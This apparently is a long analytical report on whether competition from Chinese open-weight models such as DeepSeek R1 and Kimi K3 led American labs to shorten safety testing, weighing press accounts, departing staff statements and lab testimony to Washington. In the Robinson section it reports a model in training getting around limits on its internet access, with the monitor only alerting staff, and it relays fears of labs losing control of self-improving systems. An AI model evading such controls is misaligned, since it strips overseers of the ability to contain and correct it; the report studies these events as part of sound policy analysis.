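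The one direct claim that Meta cut safety testing comes from Intelligibberish's *Meta Pushed Llama 4 Out the Door Over Safety Team Objections* (2026), which says that Meta's safety researchers complained of too little time and asked for a delay. The article is unsigned and credits internal documents that Futurism supposedly uncovered, but it doesn't reproduce them or name the researchers, so it is too weak to count as evidence. Even if the claim is right, the cause the article gives, "business-driven release schedules", would be an internal one.

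There is better evidence about how Meta tested other products. In a New Mexico trial, the computer scientist Damon McCoy testified that internal documents showed Meta had released its Reels and chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*).

### Kimi K3 and the threat to revenue

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-weight model. Moonshot said K3 performed nearly as well as Anthropic's Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). The US government had abruptly withdrawn Fable and another Anthropic model, Mythos, a month earlier.

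David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, reacted to Kimi K3 by saying "This is how you lose the AI race" and complaining that regulation held American companies back, according to *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026). Sacks doesn't work for a lab, and his complaint is an argument for releasing models faster in future, not evidence that K3 had already made anyone hurry.

The commercial argument is stronger. A company that doesn't want to send its data to China can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese labs "the global default for open-weight AI". According to *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026), K3 revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, though analysts expected demand for computing power to keep rising. If customers leave for a cheaper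 model, an American lab has the same reason to hurry that Google had when ChatGPT threatened its search ads. China would then matter as a competitor for sales, even to executives who don't care which country leads in AI.

Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*. Publishing the weights would let other companies host the model and serve the customers Moonshot couldn't.

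But a lab that is losing customers can lower its prices or give users more for their money instead of testing less. The headline of a 2026 article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), *Kimi逼得两大巨头改变定价？*, suggests that Kimi may have forced OpenAI and Anthropic to change their pricing. This overstates the Chinese rival's role, because the article mostly describes the two American companies competing with each other for users, as they already were when Kimi's K3 came out. OpenAI temporarily lifted its five-hour usage limits, and Anthropic raised the weekly allowance for its coding tool by half.

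A lab can also ask for stricter rules. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large American labs are warning about AI's risks just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. If the labs are using safety laws to protect their sales, Chinese competition could lead to more required testing. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has attacked open weights more bluntly, warning that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism" (quoted in Krywko).

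Chinese models could also weaken safety work without changing release dates. An American lab could argue that there is little point in testing for, or guarding against, an ability already available in a model anyone can download. An open-weight Chinese model could trigger the clause in OpenAI's safety rules that lets the company adjust its requirements after a rival's release. Hall argues in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the popularity of these models already shows the limits of safeguards that developers control.

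### Which links each case has

The table applies the three links to each case.

| Case | Was a Chinese model named? | Did the release come earlier because of it? | Was there less safety testing because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Yes: R1, by Altman, who didn't say which releases would move | Possibly | No complaint; the system card came out with the model |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Yes: R1, by Altman in general terms and by a blogger | Possibly; the blogger called it unconfirmed | Unclear; the system card was late, but OpenAI says it tested before the launch |
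| Llama 4, April 2025 | Yes: R1, by CNBC's sources, as a reason for the redesign | Probably not; Meta postponed the release at least twice | Only an unsupported claim, which blames business schedules |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Yes: K3, by analysts and a presidential adviser | No particular release identified | No particular test identified |

Testers of OpenAI's o3 described a severe cut in testing time, but DeepSeek appears only in some retellings of their account, such as ZDNET's.

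No insider is known to have linked R1 to o3's short testing, but R1 may have contributed. In January 2025 Altman promised earlier releases because of R1, and BGR guessed that he meant o3. In April, o3's testers complained that they had only days to test it.

### Whether the silence means anything

Insiders in the cases from 2022 to 2024 may well have left out Chinese models because those models were too far behind. If so, competition with China probably didn't cause those rushed releases. The gap is smaller now, though, so the early cases are a poor guide to how labs will behave.

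The o3 case is harder to explain this way. R1 had shaken the stock market three months earlier, so OpenAI's testers and staff had good reason to think of DeepSeek, yet the Financial Times' account apparently focused on American companies. However, this is only one case, and DeepSeek was still new.

By 2026 Chinese labs were closer to their American competitors. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. The model ranked first on a leaderboard for website coding, ahead of Claude Fable 5, though it still trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that researchers thought open-weight models were helping China catch up. If Chinese competition now shortens tests, evidence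 of this should appear in insiders' accounts of releases from mid-2026 onward.

Another possibility is that reporters didn't ask testers which competitors were behind the rush. If testers don't know why they were hurried, a reporter may fill in the most familiar competitors. Competition is also easier to report when it can be tied to a date. GPT-4o came out the day before Google's conference, whereas customers move to a cheap Chinese model gradually. The press may therefore have missed some Chinese influence. But reporters readily brought up DeepSeek in 2025. AIwire connected it to deep research within days, and writers who retold the o3 story added it to their versions. If a tester had blamed DeepSeek directly, they would probably have reported it.

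The classification could also hide some of China's influence. Suppose a lab loses customers to Kimi, raises the sales target for its next model and cuts tests to meet it. A tester who knows only about the target would blame that, and the report would be classed as giving an internal cause. It would count as blaming a foreign rival only if the reporter also talked to someone who knew about the lost customers.

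## How departing staff explained the rush

Former OpenAI and Anthropic staff who publicly complained of haste usually blamed their own company's priorities or a race among AI labs in general. Of eleven prominent people who left, none blamed a Chinese model for a rushed release, and only one blamed a named American competitor for another lab's speed. None said how many days testers had with a particular model. Their statements are useful evidence of how the labs treated safety work, but they add little to the figures anonymous testers gave for GPT-4o and o3.

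### Products and shipping dates

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act on human goals and values), resigned the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-4o. On May 17, 2024, Leike wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In posts that Lawfare quotes, Leike added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the company's computing resources.

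Leike was describing several years and didn't mention a model, so the date of his statement doesn't make it a comment on GPT-4o's one-week test. He lacked computing power for research, which is a different problem from lacking time to test a finished product. He knew about the computing shortage directly, but the preparedness team, which he didn't lead, ran the tests for catastrophic risks. He blamed an internal cause, product priorities, across the company as a whole.

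Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Lawfare went further than Leike and concluded that OpenAI was apparently no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. That seems too strong, since OpenAI had just gone to considerable expense to test GPT-4o for those risks.

William Saunders, who worked on the same team as Leike and resigned in February 2024, came closer to describing rushed tests. In a podcast interview that The Washington Post quoted that July, he said safety work was repeatedly rushed to meet shipping dates. In September, he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigor, and that the whole industry had incentives to develop quickly.

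The Post used Saunders's remark in its article about GPT-4o, but he had left about three months before that launch and can't have seen the test the article was about. His remark is first-hand evidence that the habit of rushing was older than GPT-4o, which weakens the idea that Google's conference alone explains it. He had also left before the release of o1, which came out five days before he testified to the Senate. Saunders named no rival as the reason for the shipping dates, so they count as an internal cause.

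Helen Toner left OpenAI's board in November 2023 after voting to fire Altman. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. That month, she and Tasha McCauley, another former director, wrote in The Economist that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. She blamed leadership and the pursuit of profit, both internal causes. She later testified in *Musk v. Altman* about a specific release, GPT-4 Turbo, but she described a skipped review rather than a shortened test, and she didn't say a competitor was the reason for it.

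Toner sat on the board that was supposed to supervise the people who set launch dates, but her main complaint was that the board didn't know what was going on, so she had less insight into those dates than her title suggests. She had also clashed with Altman over *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that an outside review had found that the old board didn't fire Altman over product safety or the pace of development. That finding is about why the directors acted, and Altman could still have misled them about safety.

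### The people who blamed a race

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. That June, he told The New York Times that OpenAI was recklessly racing to be first, but he didn't name the competitors it was racing against.

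Kokotajlo also said colleagues had told him that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Kokotajlo didn't say why Microsoft lacked approval, so his general remark about a race doesn't explain it.

In August 2024, he told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak to every AGI safety researcher's reasons for resigning, but suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, OpenAI's own researchers would have found it harder to publish evidence of a rush.

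Steven Adler, the safety researcher who had praised OpenAI's commitment to fine-tuning tests, announced in January 2025 that he had left the previous November. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He argued that even a lab that wants to be careful has to worry that others will cut corners to catch up, which pushes all of them to speed up. His is perhaps the clearest account from departing staff of how competition could shorten tests at a lab whose leaders would rather not shorten them.

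Adler published this on the day that DeepSeek's success sent technology stocks down, but he had resigned two months before DeepSeek released R1. His argument applies equally well to competition from Google or Anthropic. Because of DeepSeek's success, Fortune (2025) placed his comments amid growing attention to an AI race between the United States and China, and quoted Altman's welcome to DeepSeek. A reader could easily conclude from this coverage, wrongly, that Adler left because of Chinese competition.

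Jacob Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and quit about four months later, according to 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article that retells New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees. Before leaving, he had come to fear that humans might lose control of the research itself with the models his colleagues were about to train, or with the generation after them. Researchers still had to supply ideas and direction at the time, but he thought the next models might supply their own.

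Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that relays a Wall Street Journal report, writes that Coxon feared labs were racing to build self-improving systems that no one would be able to control. Coxon thought that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Unlike most critics, he was in a position to know what Anthropic expected of its next models, but his forecast was about the industry and didn't address how long anyone had tested a model before its release. He described the race as part of the danger, but didn't say that it had made Anthropic cut a particular test.

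Coxon also thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but considered the current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). The two disagree less than Coxon's resignation might suggest, because Hubinger concedes much of the long-term danger and Coxon was mostly worried about models that Anthropic hadn't trained yet.

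### Zarkesh on Anthropic's reasons

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and quit around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh tried to explain how a company founded by people who worried about AI came to speed up its development. The letter is the most detailed account by a departing employee of how labs use their rivals to justify haste.

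Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's staff sincerely believe their company is likelier than its competitors to do good. If they're right, the world benefits when Anthropic stays ahead, which makes it easier to defend compromising on safety to avoid falling behind. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much justification it took to make any decision that risked falling behind. The argument also depends on rivals being bad. The better Anthropic thinks of OpenAI, the harder it is to justify its own speed, so the company has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, and of Altman in particular.

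According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think it desirable to push toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zarkesh says Anthropic also backed away from safety policies "in the name of competitive pressures". For example, it removed its promise to unilaterally pause capabilities work under certain conditions. It also decided to drop zero data retention, an arrangement under which a company doesn't keep its customers' data, and then reversed the decision.

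The first example is closely related to shortened testing, although neither example is a case of it. A lab that has promised to stop if its safety work falls behind has a reason to give that work enough time, and it loses that reason if it drops the promise. The letter is therefore relevant to any future shortening of tests at Anthropic, though it isn't evidence that any has occurred.

In the letter, Zarkesh also reverses the usual direction of blame, accusing Anthropic of putting competitive pressure on its domestic rivals OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic has sped up Chinese labs through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and that its hawkish views of China have hindered international cooperation. Zarkesh doesn't give Chinese progress as a reason for anything Anthropic did.

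Zarkesh had seen Anthropic's decisions from the inside for almost two years, though as a research manager rather than someone who tested models for release. The claim about pressure on OpenAI and Google is weaker evidence. Zarkesh never mentions having worked at either company, and formed part of this view after leaving Anthropic, during hundreds of conversations with safety researchers, journalists and people at other labs. Employees of competing labs may be right that Anthropic forced the pace, but they have an obvious interest in saying so.

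In the letter, Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These sacrifices are in tension with the claim that the company can't bear to fall behind. The pressure may have eased during 2026, or Anthropic may always have been more willing to slow down than Zarkesh thought.

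Miles Brundage is the only other one of the eleven who connected a national rivalry with cutting corners. He advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI and was leading a policy team there when he announced his departure in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). In his farewell post, he warned that if democratic countries treat AI as a race against autocratic ones, labs will be more likely to cut corners on safety and security. He was criticizing the belief in a race, and he didn't claim that it had already affected a release or that a Chinese lab was close behind.

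### Robinson and the culture of launching

David Robinson, who left OpenAI and has spoken under his own name, helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). After three and a half years there, he described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

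Twelve launches in three and a half years is one every three and a half months on average, and OpenAI may have had others that he didn't oversee. At that pace, the company could give each model six months of testing, as it did with GPT-4, only by testing several at once.

Robinson explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay published on October 3, 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks is needed. He blamed the company's culture, especially what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He gave the break-in at Hugging Face as an example.

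*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a long paraphrase of the essay by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, adds a second incident, in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. The monitoring system should have shut the model down, but it only alerted staff.

Robinson described an internal cause, company culture. A company that expects to find its mistakes after launch has less reason to look for them before, even if it has no close rival. He traced this habit to Silicon Valley, where extreme confidence has led to success, while dangerous technologies call for humility. He never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or managing risk in the financial system. This is a first-hand observation, but OpenAI is a large company and he could have missed them.

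The case for iterative deployment is that testers can't foresee everything millions of users will do, so some problems only show up after release. Robinson's answer depends on how bad the failures might be. Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, had written of a real near-term risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Robinson argued that if he is right, the company can't rely on learning from its mistakes, because it might not get another try. That seems right for a model that could escape or help build a weapon, but it's fine to release a model that gives bad travel advice and fix it later.

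Robinson's explanation also leaves open whether the company rushed out of habit or because a competitor such as Google was about to launch. The two would probably look much the same to someone on the safety team, and none of the passages quoted in the news coverage names a competitor. Robinson was closer to the reports that accompany a launch than to the decision about its date, so it makes sense to trust him on how little care the schedule allowed but to be less sure about what determined the schedule.

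OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don’t become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" (Reuters). It told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It had also held back a model that same week, canceling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. But holding back a model that failed its tests doesn't resolve the complaint about culture, because Robinson wanted layers of backup and slow, careful planning, as in a nuclear power plant, so that safety wouldn't depend on catching each bad model at the end.

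### Departures that explain something else

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 because it decided to put advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) quotes her warning that the company was building an economic engine that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Her essay was about how advertising would affect users who had told the chatbot their secrets. She didn't accuse OpenAI of rushing a release, so the essay belongs under "no cause given", although the revenue motive she described might well lead the company to shorten a test one day.

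Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, left in the same week and wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. The article's introduction groups the departing researchers together as warning about, among other things, companies rushing to make money from AI, so a reader could easily attribute that complaint to Sharma, although he hadn't made it.

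Two founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also left that week, with friendly farewells and no accusations. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI who had helped lead its post-training work, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Brundage wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and said OpenAI had offered to support his work. The eight people in New York Magazine's article left for various reasons, including opposition to military contracts and the belief that they could study unemployment better from outside (虎嗅网).

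When staff leave on polite terms, that is weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because people who want to work in the industry again have good reason to be gracious. But not every safety researcher who resigns is protesting against short testing periods.

The table lists the explanations that the eleven departing staff gave. "Scope" means what each explanation covers, which is always more than the testing of one model.

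| Person | Position | Explanation for the hurry | Scope | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | Director, OpenAI | Leadership and profit | OpenAI and the industry | Internal cause (stated) |
| Saunders | Safety researcher, OpenAI | Shipping dates | OpenAI | Internal cause (stated) |
| Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | Racing to be first to AGI | OpenAI | Unnamed competition (stated) |
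| Leike | Head of alignment, OpenAI | Product priorities | OpenAI | Internal cause (stated) |
| Brundage | Policy adviser, OpenAI | None for any past release | Industry | No cause given |
| Adler | Safety researcher, OpenAI | Labs that cut corners to catch up | Industry | Unnamed competition (stated) |
| Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | None | Anthropic | No cause given |
| Hitzig | Research scientist, OpenAI | None (objected to advertising) | OpenAI | No cause given |
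| Zarkesh | Research manager, Anthropic | "Competitive pressures"; Anthropic's effect on OpenAI and Google | Anthropic and the industry | Unnamed competition (stated); domestic rival (stated) |
| Coxon | Capabilities researcher, OpenAI and Anthropic | A race to build self-improving systems | Industry | Unnamed competition (side by side) |
| Robinson | Head of safety transparency work, OpenAI | Culture | OpenAI | Internal cause (stated) |

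### The cost of speaking

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce them and released most former staff from the agreement. 虎嗅网 still listed agreements that tie equity to silence among the restrictions people may face when leaving AI companies.

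In June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed it by name. Six others signed anonymously, four of them current OpenAI employees and two former ones. The signatories asked the companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because these mainly cover illegal acts, and much of what worried them wasn't yet illegal. Rushing a safety test, for example, wasn't illegal at the time. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

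The letter's signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". This explains why outsiders hear little about rushed tests, but the signatories didn't say why the tests are rushed, describe any release or name a competitor.

Even former employees who are free to criticize usually can't reveal confidential information. They can complain generally about culture and products, but they can't share most of the details that would identify a cause, such as the date on an old launch calendar or a message about Google's plans. This may be why anonymous sources named Google as the reason for GPT-4o's launch date and people who spoke under their own names didn't. If so, the eleven statements understate how often insiders blame a particular rival. They could also understate how often insiders blame Chinese rivals, but the anonymous accounts of testing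 at OpenAI suggest that the missing names are more likely to be American.

The dismissals at OpenAI in the fall of 2026 show that the risk didn't end with the old contracts. At the beginning of October, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust that its work depends on. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that had complained of too little time with o3, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

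Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, took a position between the two sides. He didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic step (爱范儿). Without that, outsiders can't say who is right. Even so, an employee wondering whether to tell an evaluator about a shrinking schedule could conclude that it's safer to keep quiet. Bot Mutiny notes that no connection has been reported between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

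### How far to trust people who left

People who leave and write about it are an unusual group. Employees who thought the tests were long enough are more likely to have stayed, and those who stayed can't easily publish an essay about the testing. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, which makes each account from there more noticeable and less representative. This selection probably also affects which causes people name. Employees who blame management have a strong reason to leave, while those who think competition forces every lab to hurry may see little point in resigning from one of them. Departing staff would then blame internal causes more often than the staff as a whole.

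Some readers of Robinson's essay also doubted him because of his money. One proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how much of its stock they hold and have sold (爱范儿). Disclosure would be useful, but owning OpenAI shares is mostly a reason not to criticize the company, because a shareholder loses money if the criticism hurts it. As another reader observed, wealth affects who speaks more than what they say, since people without savings rarely dare to speak.

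A new employer is a better reason for caution. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after his posts about OpenAI, and Anthropic benefits when people think OpenAI neglects safety. But he wrote the posts before he announced the move, and Altman accepted their substance. Zarkesh wrote a letter against the interests of a former employer and praised a competitor, OpenAI, for publishing information about how well its models predict text. Coxon criticized both of the labs he had worked for, so it's hard to see whom his account would help.

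The main limit of this testimony is that none of the eleven set a launch date. Leike could see how much computing power his team got, and Robinson could see how fast the launches came. The people who set the dates, or had to defend them to the testers, have said much less about them in public. Mira Murati reportedly told the safety teams that GPT-4o's date couldn't change. When she left OpenAI a few months later, in September 2024, she said she wanted the time and space for her own exploration.

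## Public statements about China compared with insiders' explanations

OpenAI's leaders mostly cited China when they spoke to Washington about competition in 2024 and 2025. When people close to the company's releases explained the short tests to reporters, any competitor they named was usually American, especially Google. These statements rarely contradict each other, because the leaders were discussing national policy and, apart from Sam Altman's promise to bring some releases forward after DeepSeek's R1, didn't give China as the reason for a launch date. But OpenAI also cited China in arguing against state laws that might have required more testing.

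### Altman's article and the GPT-4o accounts

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in The Washington Post on July 25, 2024, Altman wrote that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian version, with "no third option". He wrote that the United States was ahead but that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it. He named Russia and China, and cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

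Altman asked for better protection against the theft of models and training data, many more data centers and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and international norms for developing AI. He suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the norms, and he wanted to keep talking to China. The day before, he had complained to Axios that he wasn't seeing "the level of seriousness that this warrants" from the government (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

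Thirteen days before Altman's article, the same newspaper had reported that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Its reporters wrote that the episode raised questions about the government's reliance on AI companies to police themselves, according to the Sun Journal reprint. Altman didn't respond to this in his article or mention GPT-4o, the length of safety tests or any American competitor. He wrote about American AI companies as if they were all on one side.

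The article therefore goes under "no cause given", though a reader could infer from it that OpenAI had hurried GPT-4o because of China. China isn't blamed in the insiders' accounts in The Post, The Wall Street Journal or Fortune either. The Post's sources blamed a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, while the other two later reported that OpenAI wanted to upstage Google's conference.

Competition with China is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's release date, even if Altman believed everything he wrote about it. He described a contest that would take years, and most of what he asked for would take years to build. Two more weeks of testing in May 2024 would hardly have affected who leads in 2030, but OpenAI would have missed its chance to launch the day before Google's event.

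Mira Murati had delayed other products, so general impatience alone doesn't explain why OpenAI wouldn't move this date. A company that sees itself in a national contest could be impatient with even small delays because they add up, but that impatience would have applied to the other products too.

Critics of Altman's op-ed focused on regulation. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, saw a "general undertone" that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), but thought the op-ed fell short on the wider problem. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, mentioned the launch of GPT-4o only because one of its voices sounded like the actor Scarlett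 Johansson.

### What OpenAI told Washington in 2025

In early 2025, the White House requested ideas for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply of March 13, signed by Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs, was much harder on China than Altman's article, in which he had wanted dialogue. Lehane wanted to bar China from American AI systems and coordinate global bans on Chinese AI infrastructure such as Huawei's chips.

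Lehane wrote that DeepSeek had shown America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing", though he called the reasoning of its R1 model "at best on par with several US models".

He then used China to support two requests that OpenAI had its own reasons to make. He wanted federal law to override state rules on the security of frontier models, citing as an example SB 1047, a California bill that never became law. He argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so China gains when American companies have to comply. He also wanted companies to be free to train on copyrighted material under the fair use doctrine. He wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use all the data they like and American companies can't.

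The first request is directly relevant to testing, because a state law setting a minimum testing period would be the sort of rule Lehane wanted to override. He proposed replacing such rules with a voluntary partnership in which companies could test models at secure government sites. But he didn't claim that China had forced OpenAI to shorten any test.

Less than a month later, the Financial Times reported on o3's short tests and apparently named Meta, Google and xAI, none of which Lehane had named as a rival.

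In his written statement for the May 8 Senate hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman again wanted American AI to prevail over "an authoritarian one", this time without naming China. He also wrote that "we red-team relentlessly". Of OpenAI's public statements, this claim comes closest to conflicting with what its testers said, but it concerns the tests rather than which competitor mattered. Both accounts could be accurate, since testers can work relentlessly for a few days and still need more time.

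The official record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that the choice of competitor depended on the question. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked whether America or China was winning. Altman replied that the best models were American, "including some models from our company OpenAI and Google", and that the lead was "not a huge amount of time". He grouped OpenAI with Google, which OpenAI had reportedly tried to upstage a year earlier.

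In a written question, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked about the risk of customers getting stuck with one AI supplier. Altman answered that AI was "a highly competitive space, with lots of companies developing advanced model capabilities". Emphasizing commercial rivals helped OpenAI this time, because a crowded market makes it harder for one supplier to lock in its customers.

Cruz also asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy handed prior approval" process like Europe's, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarized this as opposition to requiring developers to vet their systems before release. But Altman was objecting to government approval, and didn't say that companies should be free to skip their own tests.

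Altman's position was still a large change from 2023, when he had proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said it wasn't, but that he had become more afraid of rules going too far.

Schatz asked in a written follow-up whether one of the board's core responsibilities is to make sure OpenAI tests its models thoroughly before release. Altman described OpenAI's "extensive safety testing" and a board committee that oversees major releases, but didn't answer yes or no. He didn't mention China or say that competition of any kind limited the time for testing.

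Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, came closer to using China as an argument for speed. He wrote in his prepared statement that the contest for influence in other countries would probably go to "the fastest first mover". He was referring to exports of American technology, and he cited Huawei's success in selling telecommunications equipment. Smith didn't argue for releasing models early, though similar reasoning could be used to justify it.

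In late October, OpenAI (2025) again raised the theme of national competition in a letter to the White House science office, writing about "maintaining the country's lead in AI" and the energy this would require. Five weeks later, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo, which reporters connected mainly to Google.

### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic also sent the White House their ideas for the action plan, according to Just Security. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* said that tech platforms were "using DeepSeek's success to push for controversial policies". The article disclosed that its author had a partner at Anthropic and co-hosted a podcast at The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI.

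Google's and Meta's public statements are hard to compare with insiders' accounts from the same months, because no credible insider has said that either company cut testing short to keep up with a competitor. The public accounts of Gemini's launch don't show whether Google's managers were worried about OpenAI that spring.

On July 27, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory safety testing" and for tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques that help China develop powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The next day, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments.

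Two people who left Anthropic soon afterward described the competition differently. Shaya Zarkesh blamed "competitive pressures" rather than Chinese progress. Jacob Coxon saw a race between two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Other accounts of his resignation had not named the competitors. Coxon did not say that Anthropic had shortened a particular test.

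### The calls to slow down in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios, they asked Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI began advancing beyond human control.

The petition suggests that staff, too, think internationally about policy. An American law could slow a race between OpenAI and Google, but the signatories evidently thought that slowing AI would require other countries to take part.

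On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes. He didn't think any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. The passages Curi and colleagues quote don't mention China or a particular American competitor.

Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave China as a reason not to slow down: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Altman and Lehane had been warning Washington about China since 2024, so OpenAI may have helped spread the argument that was now an obstacle for its chief scientist.

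Altman's position had changed less than it might seem. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra and stressed that the review was voluntary, adding "but we of course did it". This is consistent with both his 2025 attack on mandatory approval and Lehane's proposal for a voluntary partnership.

The table sets the public statements beside what insiders said at about the same time.

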